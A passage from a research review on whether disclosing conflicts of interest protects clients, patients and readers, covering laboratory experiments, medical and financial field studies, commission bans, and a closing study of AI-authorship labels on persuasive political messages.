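Cain and Banker object that disclosure worked in all three sets of favourable experiments because it was unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. If you have just learned that an adviser's last figure was outside the possible range, "I earn more if you guess high" is damning. In ordinary life, an adviser can nearly always plausibly deny lying. A physician who consults for a drug company and prescribes its painkiller may well believe that the patient needs it. Even some analysts who recommended Enron's shares could plausibly have believed in them. Church and Kuang had conceded part of this in their own paper, noting that outside the laboratory a client often can't tell whether advice turned out badly because of bias or bad luck.

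Cain has a stake in this argument, since it defends Cain's own experiments against their critics. The designs themselves allow a partial test.

| Experiment | What advisers knew | Could clients catch a lie and act on it? | Bias after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars | A wide range, plus a close look | Rarely | Higher |
| House prices | Tax values and comparable sales | Rarely | Higher |
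| Deck and Tracy | Photographs of the jars | Rarely | Higher |
| Koch and Schmidt | A very narrow range | Often | Lower |
| Church and Kuang | A range outside which advice was wrong | Yes, through automatic penalties | Lower |
| Sah and Loewenstein, conflict unavoidable | The exact number | No | Higher |
| Sah and Loewenstein, conflict avoidable | The exact number | No | Lower |

The first five rows support Cain and Banker. Comparing Deck and Tracy with Koch and Schmidt supports them especially well, because both experiments gave advisers a reputation to protect, but disclosure helped only where clients could often see that an adviser had lied. However, these experiments also differed in other ways, and none varied deniability while holding everything else fixed.

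The dot experiments fit less well. Every adviser knew the exact number of filled dots, so anyone who overstated it was knowingly lying. Disclosure still made the advice much worse when the conflict was unavoidable. So disclosure can fail even when advisers know they are lying, and the deciding factor seems to be whether the client can find out. But when advisers could refuse the conflict, disclosure helped even though clients could not catch a lie. Cain and Banker do not discuss that experiment, and their objection does not explain its result.

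Some of the advice in the coin-jar experiment was hard to excuse. Advisers suggested values as high as $96 for jars they knew held at most $30.

The experiments in which disclosure backfired also differ from real life. Cain and Banker are surely right that many conflicted doctors believe what they tell their patients. But the advisers who valued houses privately estimated about $200,000 to $204,000 on average, whether or not they had a conflict. Those with a conflict recommended prices up to $50,000 higher, so they were exaggerating knowingly. The only hint of sincere bias comes from the coin jars, where conflicted advisers' private estimates were a little over a dollar higher than other advisers', a difference that could be due to chance. A doctor who sincerely overrates a sponsor's drug is not limiting a deliberate exaggeration, and so has less restraint to abandon once the patient has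 been warned. Disclosure might therefore do less harm than it did in the coin-jar experiment, but it would also be less likely to improve the advice, because the doctor sees nothing in it to correct.

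## Laboratory experiments on recipients: pressure to comply and misplaced trust

Disclosure can also change how people respond to advice, even when the advice is no worse than before. A client who learns about an adviser's commission may be more likely to follow the advice, either because refusing becomes awkward or because the admission makes the adviser seem more expert. Researchers have produced both effects in experiments, mostly with small stakes.

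### How a warning can become a request

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) describe six experiments with pairs of strangers. For the first, they recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh. One person in each pair advised the other, the chooser, on which of two lotteries to enter. The prize in each lottery depended on the roll of a die. Lottery A's best prize was a $20 Amazon voucher, and nothing in lottery B was worth more than about $5. In a pilot study, 98% of people preferred A.

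Most of the advisers had a conflict of interest, because they could win a prize of their own only if the chooser picked B. Some had to copy out a statement revealing this, and the rest were told not to mention it. The adviser then gave the chooser a form with a recommendation and the full list of prizes, and watched the chooser decide. Choosers could see from the list that A was better.

Most conflicted advisers recommended B, the worse option, and disclosure made no clear difference to how many did. Among choosers who got this advice, 81% followed it when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 53% when the adviser did not. But their trust was lower with disclosure, at 2.86 rather than 3.35 on a five-point scale. When advisers had no conflict, only 7% of choosers took B.

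After a disclosure, choosers were more likely to say that they had wanted to help the adviser and that refusing would have been uncomfortable. They were also less pleased with their choice. Sah and colleagues call this reluctance to deny an adviser a disclosed benefit the panhandler effect, after an American word for a beggar. An adviser who says "I get a prize if you choose B" is giving a warning, but a chooser who is face to face with the adviser can hear it as a request to choose B.

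The results also hinted at moral licensing. Advisers whose choosers took B could privately choose either die to roll for their own prize. Among these advisers, 33% of those who had hidden the conflict picked A, compared with 62% of those who had disclosed it. Perhaps advisers who had kept quiet picked B to convince themselves that their advice had been honest. The second experiment showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

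The table covers all six experiments. It shows the percentage of choosers who took lottery B after their adviser recommended it.

| Situation | No disclosure | Disclosure by a third party | Disclosure by the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 53% | – | 81% |
| Prizes of up to $50 | 36% | – | 82% |
| Adviser knows about a prize that the chooser can't see | 64% | – | 87% |
| Third party compared with adviser | – | 52% | 84% |
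| Third party compared with adviser, repeated | – | 47% if the adviser doesn't know of the warning, 72% if the adviser does | 92% |
| Chooser decides after the adviser has left | 15% | – | 59% |
| Chooser decides in front of the adviser | 28% | – | 88% |
| The same choosers, after a chance to revise in private | 28% | – | 50% |

In the third-party disclosures, a note from the researchers told choosers how the adviser's reward worked. These choosers trusted the advice about as little as those whose advisers had disclosed in person, but far fewer of them followed it. Compliance was lowest when the adviser did not know about the note and the chooser could therefore refuse without seeming unhelpful.

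But the note doesn't seem to have protected choosers. In the first comparison, 52% took the bad advice after reading it, almost the same as the 53% who did so without any disclosure in the first experiment. These figures are only roughly comparable, because neither experiment with notes included a group without disclosure. Still, they suggest that disclosure by a third party avoids the extra pressure without making people much better at rejecting bad advice.

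Privacy had a similarly limited effect. When choosers decided in front of an adviser who had disclosed, 88% took B. The figure fell to 50% when they could change their minds after the adviser left. Nobody in the group without disclosure changed their mind. When choosers made their only decision after the adviser had left, disclosure still raised compliance from 15% to 59%. The adviser would find out the result days later, by whether a $5 voucher arrived by email.

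### Were the choosers just being kind?

A chooser who took B gave up a better chance of a good prize, but the adviser then won something too. Choosers learn of this trade through disclosure, and a generous person might reasonably accept it. If generosity explains the results, they are less worrying, because the choosers knowingly made a small gift.

Sah and colleagues give reasons to doubt that choosers followed the advice out of generosity. Choosers who heard the disclosure did not like their advisers any better, and in the first experiment they were less happy with their choice. Many also reversed their decision as soon as the adviser had left. When the disclosure came in a note from a third party, choosers had the same opportunity to be generous, but fewer of them took it.

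This is good evidence that pressure accounts for much of the difference between disclosure in person and disclosure by a note. It doesn't explain why so many people still chose B when the adviser was out of sight. Some may still have felt pressure, and others may have been willing to accept a slightly worse lottery so that a stranger would get a voucher.

A client deciding whether to put $30,000 into a fund could lose much more by following advice as a favor to the adviser. Raising the top prize from $20 to $50 did not weaken the effect of disclosure, but $50 is still far less than a person's life savings. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger stakes could make people more willing to refuse advice. They also note that real advisers have more to gain from pressing their clients, and that the pressure is probably greater in a long relationship than between strangers.

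### The fear of seeming suspicious

Few patients would join a clinical trial just to earn their doctor a fee, but they may not want to offend the doctor by declining. Before the doctor mentions a fee, a patient can decline for any number of reasons, such as being content with the current drug. Afterwards, declining may look like an accusation of bias. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019) studied this second pressure in *Insinuation Anxiety*. Insinuation anxiety is a reluctance to reject advice because doing so would suggest that the adviser is biased.

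In the first experiment, 112 people recruited online imagined being a patient and listened to a recording of a doctor recommending that they join a trial instead of continuing with a standard drug. For some listeners, the doctor added that the drug's manufacturer would pay a referral fee. These listeners trusted the doctor less than the others did (an average of 3.68 out of 5, compared with 4.02). They also worried more that refusing would make the doctor think they suspected bias (3.13, compared with 2.41). But they were about as willing to follow the advice as the others.

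In the next experiment, 785 people heard a doctor recommend either an early colonoscopy, against professional guidelines, or surgery at a distant centre that the doctor partly owned. The table gives average answers on the same five-point scale.

| | Trust | Worry about implying bias | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 3.91 | 2.28 | 3.73 |
| Doctor discloses | 3.41 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
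| Doctor discloses, and the law requires it | 3.47 | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Clinic discloses on a sheet of paper | 3.32 | 2.54 | 2.89 |

People worried about as much when the law required the doctor to disclose, so the worry did not depend on the doctor seeming unusually frank. They worried somewhat less when the information came from the clinic, and they were also less willing to follow the advice. Their wish to help the doctor fell after every kind of disclosure, so the panhandler effect cannot explain the worry.

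A third experiment, with 485 university alumni, involved a doctor who needed patients for a research study that would help the doctor's career. Disclosing this again reduced trust and increased worry, and whether the doctor described the benefit as large or small made little difference. A doctor who said they had nothing to gain earned more trust than one who didn't mention the subject.

Disclosure did not make people more willing to follow the advice in any of these medical experiments, and in two of them it made people less willing. That may have protected some participants, since turning down a colonoscopy that goes against the guidelines is probably sensible. In most groups, average worry was below the midpoint of the scale, so people tended to disagree that they felt worried.

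Sah, Loewenstein and Cain argue that people who only imagine a consultation underestimate how uncomfortable it is to refuse a real doctor. To test this with real choices, they sent a man in business-casual clothes onto a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island to offer passengers $5 for filling in a short survey. Afterwards, passengers could take the $5 or enter a lottery that paid between $0 and $10, with an average of $4.72.

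Only 8% of the passengers who received no advice chose the lottery. When the man recommended it, 20% did. When he mentioned before recommending it that he would get a small bonus if they picked it, 42% did, although they trusted him less. A fourth group heard instead that the lottery carried some risk, and 17% chose it, so a longer conversation alone does not explain the higher rate in the bonus group.

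This is the clearest case of disclosure increasing compliance outside the die-roll experiments, but it has several weaknesses. The bad advice cost passengers only 28 cents on average. The effect appeared only among women, 47% of whom chose the lottery after the disclosure, compared with 15% of those who got the advice alone. For men the figures were 29% and 32%. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and the same man gave the advice throughout, so a different adviser might have produced a different pattern. Women also reported more insinuation anxiety and more pressure to help, so the experiment can't show which of the two led them to choose the lottery.

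### When admitting a bias sounds like expertise

In the experiments described so far, disclosure reduced trust, even when compliance rose. But disclosure can increase trust if people take it as a sign that the adviser is competent (an expertise cue). A client who hears "I earn 5% on this fund" might conclude that the adviser knows the fund well.

Surgeons sometimes tell patients about their own bias towards surgery. For men with early prostate cancer, surgery, radiation and careful monitoring are about equally effective, but specialists tend to prefer their own treatment. In one survey, 79% of male surgeons would have chosen surgery for themselves, and 92% of radiation specialists would have chosen radiation. A surgeon who admits this preference presumably wants the patient to consider the alternatives.

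Sunita Sah, Angela Fagerlin and Peter Ubel analysed recorded consultations with 219 patients at four hospitals for US military veterans, in a study described in the University of Utah's *When Doctors Admit Bias, Patients Are More Likely to Trust Them* (2016). Of the 35 patients who heard their surgeon admit a bias, 25 (71%) went on to favour surgery, compared with 47 (26%) of the other 184.

These figures can't show that the admissions caused the difference, because the surgeons decided whom to tell. The two groups had been about equally interested in surgery before the consultations, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for factors such as the stage of the cancer. But surgeons who admitted a bias also recommended surgery more forcefully, and that, rather than the admission, may have persuaded their patients. Surgeons may also have been more likely to mention a bias once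 a patient was leaning towards surgery. The size of the difference also seems to depend on what counts as an admission. An earlier analysis of recordings from four veterans' hospitals counted admissions to 58 of 243 patients and found a smaller gap, with 43% of those patients choosing surgery compared with 27% of the others.

The researchers therefore ran a randomised experiment with 447 men who did not have prostate cancer. All watched an actor playing a surgeon describe surgery and radiation, and one group also saw the surgeon admit a bias. In that group, 74% chose surgery, compared with 64% of the others. This 10-point difference is much smaller than the 45-point difference in the consultations, so something other than disclosure probably caused most of the difference there.

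Among the men who heard the disclosure, 66% thought the surgeon was likely to be biased, compared with 40% of the others. Yet they also rated the surgeon as more trustworthy and competent, and the disclosure moved their decisions further in the direction of the bias.

The wording may account for some of this. The actor used a line from one of the recorded consultations: "I'm a surgeon so I know more about surgery than radiation." A surgeon who says this admits a bias but also claims expertise, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. A financial disclosure would not normally include a claim of expertise.

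But payment can have a similar effect. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) describes five experiments with blog posts. In several of them, people aged 18 to 24 read a popular blogger's post about making a small home seem bigger, which also praised a website that lists flats to rent. Some readers also saw a notice in large, bold type that the website had paid for the review. These readers trusted the blogger more, especially as an expert, and were more inclined to take the advice and visit the website. Perhaps they assumed that a company would only pay someone who knew the subject.

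The researchers also looked at more than 150,000 posts from leading fashion and beauty blogs. Only 346 disclosed a conflict of interest, and comments on those posts were more positive than comments on the others. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the bloggers who disclosed may have been unusual or more popular to begin with.

### Does it help to think about the notice?

Fewer than half of the readers who saw the payment notice could recall it. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson think that people who are busy with the rest of a page take in a notice without considering what it means, and react to it as a general sign of professionalism. To test this, they asked some readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure. These readers found the post less persuasive, and only they saw the blogger as more biased. Thinking about the disclosure removed much of the unwanted boost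 it had given the post, but in many cases the post was still no less persuasive than it had been without any notice.

This explanation fits the blog experiments better than the surgeon video, because most of the men who heard the surgeon's admission did recognise the bias. They may have thought about it only when the researchers asked, or they may have seen no contradiction between being biased towards surgery and being a good surgeon. In the second case, more thought would not have changed much.

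Thinking about an adviser's motives may also do little to reduce the influence of a number the adviser gives. *The Burden of Disclosure* notes that, because of anchoring, even clearly biased advice often affects people's judgement. A client might think hard about the adviser's commission and still start from the adviser's figure of $30,000.

### When the advice was good

In most of these experiments, the adviser's recommendation was bad for the recipient, or at least questionable. But honest advisers often have to disclose conflicts too. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments with a total of 1,766 people to test how disclosure affects honest advisers.

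The first experiment used two lotteries presented as investment portfolios. Portfolio A paid $17 on average and portfolio B paid $13. All 374 participants received written advice online to choose A. Some also read a mandatory disclosure that the adviser would receive a $10 bonus if they did. Since A was also the better choice for participants, the advice had no bias to correct.

| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
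|---|---|---|
| Adviser's trustworthiness, out of 7 | 4.96 | 4.54 |
| Wanted a different adviser next time | 14% | 33% |
| Chose the better portfolio | 93% | 85% |

The disclosure damaged trust among clients who could not judge the advice, who might have had good reason to be careful. It also damaged trust among the half of participants who could see every possible outcome of both portfolios and check the recommendation for themselves, and it made them less likely to choose the better portfolio. Sah and Feiler conclude that people were judging the adviser's character as well as the advice, perhaps by asking what kind of person accepts such a bonus. Telling clients that the conflict came from something outside the adviser's control, such as how an employer pays its staff, reduced the penalty.

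That penalty is unfair to an honest adviser, but it may encourage advisers to avoid conflicts. In the dot experiment, many advisers refused a conflict they would have had to disclose, and those who expect clients to think less of them for having one have another reason to refuse. This works only when the conflict is avoidable, and a client who knows the adviser couldn't avoid it has less reason to hold it against them.

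Disclosure can also increase trust when advisers recommend something that costs them money. Sah and Feiler describe an emergency doctor treating a teenage girl after a minor car accident. Her father, a lawyer, demanded a neck scan and threatened to complain. The doctor advised against the scan, thinking the radiation would do more harm than good, and explained that doing it would bring in extra pay. This disclosure gave the father a reason to believe the advice. In experiments where advisers gave up a bonus, disclosure raised trust for the same reason but also lowered it because people generally distrust advisers who have conflicts, and either effect could be stronger.

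### Who discloses, when, and where people decide

For conflicts that can't be removed, *The Burden of Disclosure* recommends that someone other than the adviser disclose them, that people make important decisions away from the adviser, and that they have an easy, impersonal way to refuse. The evidence is strongest for changing who discloses, since this reduced compliance in two die-roll experiments and, to a lesser extent, in the medical one. Private decisions also helped, but much of the effect remained.

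There is less evidence about when to disclose. The die-roll experiments gave people extra time to decide, but none of the experiments compared an early notice with a late one while keeping everything else the same. An early notice could help because people would know about the conflict before they formed a view of the advice, and they would have time to think about it without an adviser waiting for an answer. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic later tried this by sending patients a letter before their appointments.

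A disclosure with all these features would probably make good advice easier to reject as well as bad. Sah and Feiler's participants had no adviser in the room to disappoint, and the disclosure was easy to notice because it was one sentence in a short message. It still roughly doubled the share who chose the worse portfolio, from 7% to 15%. A patient making the equivalent mistake would turn down a treatment they need because the doctor recommending it disclosed a fee.

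## Field studies in medicine, finance and publishing

The Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital group, tried several of the laboratory researchers' recommendations on its patients by disclosing doctors' conflicts of interest in a letter sent before the appointment.

### A letter before the appointment

*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 1,903 patients. All had appointments in 2015 or 2016 with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Some patients got an ordinary appointment reminder letter. The others got a reminder letter that also disclosed the doctor's financial ties and, depending on the version, explained the risks of such ties, the benefits, both or neither. The researchers had first tested whether patients understood the wording.

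After their appointments, 867 of 1,276 patients answered a survey. Those who had received the disclosure letter knew significantly more about their doctor's ties, and 57% of patients were aware of them. But the letter made no significant difference to trust in the doctor or the hospital, and patients who received it missed or cancelled as many appointments as the others. Explaining the risks or benefits made no difference either. The results were the same for new patients and for those who remembered the letter.

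The trial was large enough to detect the sort of fall in trust that earlier experiments had found. Its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Physician Disclosures in the Real World of Conflicting Interests*, gives a target of about 850 survey responses, enough for an 82% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points between any two versions of the letter. In the earlier experiments, people imagined a doctor disclosing a fee or a stake in a clinic, and trust fell by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The scales differ, so this comparison is rough, and the trial could have missed a smaller fall.

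The letter had little effect even though it avoided most of the problems that laboratory research had identified. Many patients noticed and remembered it. Pressure from the doctor can't explain the result, because the letter came from the hospital before the doctor had recommended anything, and patients could think about it at home.

Patients' answers suggest a different explanation. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the doctor, and 66% of patients said such disclosures were not important to their decisions about care. The researchers suspect that patients wanted to keep trusting their doctor, because finding another is hard when you are ill, and that this influenced their reasoning. But some may not have known what a $20,000 payment implied about their doctor's advice.

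The trial measured knowledge, trust and attendance, but not whether patients followed the doctor's advice or received the right treatment. For example, the researchers would not have known if a patient kept the appointment but questioned a prescription more closely.

The clinic decided that disclosure was worthwhile. Derwin, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice*, describe its policy and report two more findings from the trial. Patients wanted to know about the payments, and those who were unsure whether their doctor had a conflict trusted the doctor less. The second finding is only a correlation, and patients who already distrust a doctor may be more likely to wonder about payments.

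Under the policy, a committee reviews any doctor who earns at least $20,000 a year from a company whose products the doctor uses. About 2% of the clinic's practitioners meet this threshold. For smaller payments and low-risk treatments, a notice on the clinic's website is enough. For large payments and risky procedures, the doctor must tell the patient in conversation, even though this can make the patient feel pressure to comply. Doctors don't have to disclose anything if they use a generic drug or another company's product, so the rule also gives them a small reason to choose those alternatives.

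An earlier letter to patients had a better result, but it also contained better news. It explained how medical groups paid their doctors, and many patients had imagined something worse, perhaps because of press coverage of managed care in the 1990s. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Disclosing doctor incentives could help boost patient trust*, the physician Steven Pearson, who ran the study, recommends such letters to increase patients' loyalty, which is useful to medical groups but doesn't necessarily protect patients better.

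### Registers that few patients use

Patients see most disclosures in US medicine only if they look for them. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires drug and device companies to report what they give to doctors, from research funding to meals. Since September 2014 the government has published these reports in an online register called Open Payments.

Hwong, Sah and Lehmann (2017), in *The Effects of Public Disclosure of Industry Payments to Physicians*, asked 278 people to look for their own doctor on a website that listed payments. Only 7.9%, about 22 people, found an entry, though some of the other doctors may have had no payments to list. Participants also looked up doctors the researchers had chosen. They rated doctors who had received more than $13,000 as less honest than doctors who had received nothing (2.75 compared with 3.36) and less devoted to their patients' interests,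 but just as competent. So people do react to a large payment when they see one, at least if the doctor is a stranger. Participants who found their own doctor also gave lower honesty ratings when payments were higher, but 22 people are too few to outweigh the Cleveland Clinic's 867.

In *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues surveyed 2,180 US adults just before the national register opened and again two years later. Residents of Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont served as a comparison group because those states had already published payments under their own laws. The register did not increase the share of people who knew whether their own doctor had taken industry money. Only about 3% knew in 2016, although 65% of patients see a doctor who has taken it.

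The share of people who knew the information was public rose from 9.8% to 13.0% in states where it was new, and fell from 19.4% to 12.7% in the three comparison states, where it was not. The register therefore seemed to raise awareness by about 10 percentage points relative to the comparison states, but most of that difference came from the fall in those states. Kanter and colleagues think news coverage around the launch had briefly raised awareness there.

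The same surveys measured trust, and *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (2019) reports the results for 1,388 people who kept the same doctor throughout. On a scale from 5 to 25, trust in their own doctor started at 20.5 and fell by 0.56 points (2.7%) relative to the comparison states. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points. Since hardly anyone knew what their own doctor had received, doctors who took no money probably lost trust along with those who did. Kanter and colleagues suspect that news reports caused the decline by covering a few doctors who received far more than the 2015 median of $201.

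This is discounting without correction, applied to a whole profession. The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial, because the comparison group was only 144 people in three states, and anything else that affected trust differently in those states could have produced the same result. The finding also conflicts with the website experiment, in which looking at payments did not change trust in the profession.

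California has tried to make patients more aware of payments. Since 2023, the state has required doctors' offices to notify patients, according to AHCJ, an association of health journalists. The Cleveland Clinic's experience suggests that this could increase patients' knowledge but change little else.

### What registers do to doctors and companies

A register can affect the people listed in it even if patients ignore it. The best evidence comes from Massachusetts, which introduced a disclosure law in 2009. Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, tracked prescriptions for 262 drugs by 5,730 doctors in five states over four years. After the law, Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer brand-name drugs than doctors elsewhere, and the change came mainly from those who had prescribed the most before. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure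 of Drug Company Gifts* summarises an analysis of a smaller group of doctors at academic medical centres, which found a fall of about 4%.

Prescribing began to change before the state had published any data, so patients reacting to the data cannot have caused the change. Chao and Larkin think some doctors changed what they accepted and prescribed to avoid appearing biased. This resembles the dot experiment in which advisers turned down a conflict of interest they would have had to disclose.

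*Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) found a similar result in insurance records. It compared doctors in counties on either side of the Massachusetts border, who probably treat similar patients, and found that prescriptions fell in all three drug classes studied: statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics.

It is harder to say whether patients benefited. In Medical Xpress' *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* (2017), Manchanda explains that brand-name prescriptions fell most, as the law intended, but that generic prescriptions fell too. He worries that doctors who were watching themselves may have prescribed too little. Chao and Larkin suggest instead that company payments had led doctors to prescribe drugs to people who did not need any. Without information about patients' health, prescription counts can't show whether those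 who went without an antidepressant would have benefited from one.

These studies also can't completely isolate the effect of disclosure. The Massachusetts law required companies to report payments, but it also restricted some of the gifts and meals they could offer, and those restrictions may account for part of the change.

Evidence on how disclosure affects the payments themselves is mixed. Three studies examine what happened when disclosure became national: *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021), *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024), and *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons*, which concerns the makers of artificial hips and knees.

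| Study | Payments covered | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 16 brands of diabetes drug, 50,000 doctors | No significant change on average, but a possible rise for expensive drugs and heavy prescribers |
| Cheng and colleagues | Meals and travel from four large drug companies | Fewer doctors received meals, with no clear change in travel |
| *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws* | Payments to orthopaedic surgeons | More payments, mostly food and drink, but a lower median value, and no change in research funding |

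Timing may explain why Guo and colleagues found so little change. They looked for a change when the data went online, but companies and doctors had known for some time that publication was coming. In Massachusetts, prescribing changed during a similar waiting period, and a study that measured change only from publication would have missed some of it.

Cheng and colleagues took their figures for 2012 and 2013 from reports that companies had to publish under legal settlements, so these payments were already partly public before the national law took effect. They also had only 16 yearly totals for each comparison. Even so, the number of doctors receiving meals fell by nearly 900 a year in states bordering Massachusetts, relative to Massachusetts, and by about the same number in the comparison with Minnesota.

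None of these findings closely resembles the coin-jar experiment, in which advisers gave worse advice after disclosing a conflict. The possible increase in payments to heavy prescribers comes closest, but it concerns what companies paid, not what doctors told their patients. Unlike the coin-jar advisers, doctors named in a register can refuse the money, and a journalist may look them up. Both differences should discourage bias.

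### Peer reviewers who know about the money

Patients may lack the expertise to judge whether a payment has influenced medical advice, but journal reviewers should be better at judging its influence on research. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, tested this at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Between 2014 and 2018, they randomly assigned 838 reviewers of 1,480 submitted papers to see or not to see the authors' full disclosures before writing their reviews.

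Reviewers rated each paper's overall quality from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.74 with disclosures and 2.70 without. For papers whose authors had conflicts, it was 2.96 with disclosures and 2.85 without. Reviewers who knew about a conflict were, if anything, slightly more generous, but both differences could be due to chance. Their seven more specific ratings did not change either.

These were real reviews of real papers, so the result is hard to dismiss as a laboratory artefact. Disclosure did not change reviewers' judgements, but this does not show that the judgements were wrong. Nobody knows what rating each paper deserved, and a reviewer can reasonably ignore a conflict after checking the methods and finding them sound. However, a reviewer sees only what the authors chose to report. If a company influenced which questions the authors asked or which results they left out, the reviewer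 has little information to correct for it.

*Addressing conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, a review of research from 2010 to 2019, found three experiments that gave health professionals articles or abstracts with different disclosures. None reported an effect on how good the professionals thought the study was, how confident they were in its conclusions, or whether they expected to change their practice.

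Disclosures are also often missing or incomplete. The same review describes a study that compared conference speakers' disclosures with public payment records and found that 33% of speakers who had received payments left some out or understated them. Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, gathered 81 papers on conflict-of-interest policies in biomedical research. The share of disclosures that fully matched payment records ranged from 1% in a study of eye-research journals to 94% at a group of surgical meetings, where most speakers had nothing to declare. Among doctors who received at least $1 million from one orthopaedic device maker and later published in that field, only 15% consistently named the company.

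Graham and colleagues conclude that disclosure policies are not particularly effective at reducing the risk of bias. Their evidence is stronger on whether researchers obey the policies than on the policies' effects, which only 16 of the 81 papers examined. They recommend more research on other remedies, for which there is much less evidence.

### Mortgage brokers and the cheaper loan

In most of these studies, nobody knows what the best decision would have been. In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004), FTC economists James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo avoided this problem with an experiment in which they asked people to compare the costs of two loans.

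US mortgage lenders often paid brokers extra for arranging a loan at a higher interest rate than the borrower could have gotten. The US housing department proposed requiring brokers to disclose this payment. Banks that lend directly also profit from higher rates, but the proposal did not require them to disclose anything similar.

Lacko and Pappalardo showed more than 500 recent mortgage customers the terms of two loans, one from a broker and one from a direct lender. When the broker's loan was cheaper, about nine in ten people recognised this if they were not told what the broker was paid. Among those who were told, only about two-thirds recognised it, and more said they would choose the expensive loan. Borrowers did not need to know about the payment to choose correctly, because the stated cost of the broker's loan already reflected it. Many seem to have treated it as an extra charge, or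 as a reason to distrust the broker.

Unlike most of the field studies, this experiment measured the quality of decisions, and disclosure made them worse. But the loans were hypothetical, and a family borrowing real money might spend longer comparing offers. The result also depends partly on the rule being one-sided, because when only one of two competing sellers has to disclose a conflict, the other seems less biased than it is. If direct lenders had faced the same rule, distrust might have affected both loans about equally.

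In a joint 2019 report, *Disclosure: Why it shouldn't be the default*, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) and the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets were openly sceptical of disclosure. They argue that explaining a complicated product does not make it simpler, that notices compete with the seller's marketing for customers' attention, and that the same words affect people differently. Sellers also control much of what surrounds a notice, and can follow the rules while making it easy to overlook. One of the report's examples is a warning, required by Dutch law in loan advertisements, that borrowing money costs money. The Dutch regulator tested the warning and found no sign that it changed what people did.

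The regulators want governments to stop choosing disclosure as their first remedy, though not to abolish it, and would prefer more rules on how firms design and sell their products. Their report is a set of case studies, many of which they picked because disclosure had failed, so it can't show how often disclosure fails overall. ASIC had also just gained the power to restrict harmful products, which gave it a reason to stress the weaknesses of disclosure.

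### Banning the payment instead

Some governments had already gone further and banned commissions. Since the end of 2012, UK financial advisers have had to charge ordinary investors a fee for new advice instead of taking commission from investment companies. The Netherlands and Australia introduced similar bans in 2013. Advisers under these bans have no commission to disclose, so clients don't have to estimate how much it biased the advice and correct for it.

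A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the UK's financial regulator found that, after the ban on commissions, sales fell for products that had paid high commissions and rose for those that had paid little or nothing. This suggests that commissions had biased advice and that the ban reduced the bias.

But fewer people received advice. According to the UK government's Financial Advice Market Review (2016), the share of investment products bought without advice rose from about 40% to around two-thirds within three years. Many people with modest savings were unwilling to pay an explicit fee or could not find an adviser willing to take them on. People who lost biased advice may be better or worse off, depending on how biased it was and how well they manage alone.

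Neither set of figures has a comparison group. When the UK banned commissions, it also raised the qualifications that advisers needed, and investing online was becoming easier anyway, so the ban probably explains only part of each change.

A ban on one payment can leave other conflicts in place, as it did in Australia. The country's largest banks owned both advice firms and investment products, and the 2013 ban did not change that. When ASIC examined five of the largest institutions in 2018, 79% of the products on the lists advisers could choose from were outside products, but clients had 68% of their money in the institutions' own products. In three-quarters of the advice files ASIC sampled, the adviser had not shown that the advice was in the client's best interests.

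Some US teaching hospitals have tried a similar approach by limiting visits from drug companies' sales representatives. UCLA Anderson Review describes an earlier study, also involving Chao and Larkin, in which doctors at these hospitals prescribed fewer of the promoted drugs and more generics. After the Massachusetts law, by contrast, generic prescriptions fell or stayed flat. A switch to generics is easier to defend as good for patients than a general drop in prescribing, because it suggests that patients still got treatment, at lower cost. However, the hospitals chose to adopt these limits and may also have encouraged doctors to prescribe generics in other ways.

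## Experiments with AI-content labels and source labels

An identity label shows what a source is, for instance that software wrote an article or generated a photograph. It doesn't show anyone's interests or whether the content is slanted, so readers have to decide for themselves what the label implies. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta, Google and TikTok among the companies that label AI-generated media, and California and the European Union among the governments that have made rules about such labels.

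### Political arguments from an "expert AI model"

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI label makes a political message less persuasive. In 2024, the researchers asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, then showed them a message arguing for it. A language model had written every message, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. One group read that the information came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another read that a policy expert had written it, and a third saw no author label.

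The label was believed by 95% of people told that an AI wrote the message and 89% of those told that a human did. Without a label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. So the label gave many readers new information, but it did not detectably change how much the message persuaded them. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the rise differed by only 0.1 points between the AI label and no label. Given the margin of error, the label could have reduced persuasion by up to 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total effect. Ratings of the message's accuracy did not clearly change either.

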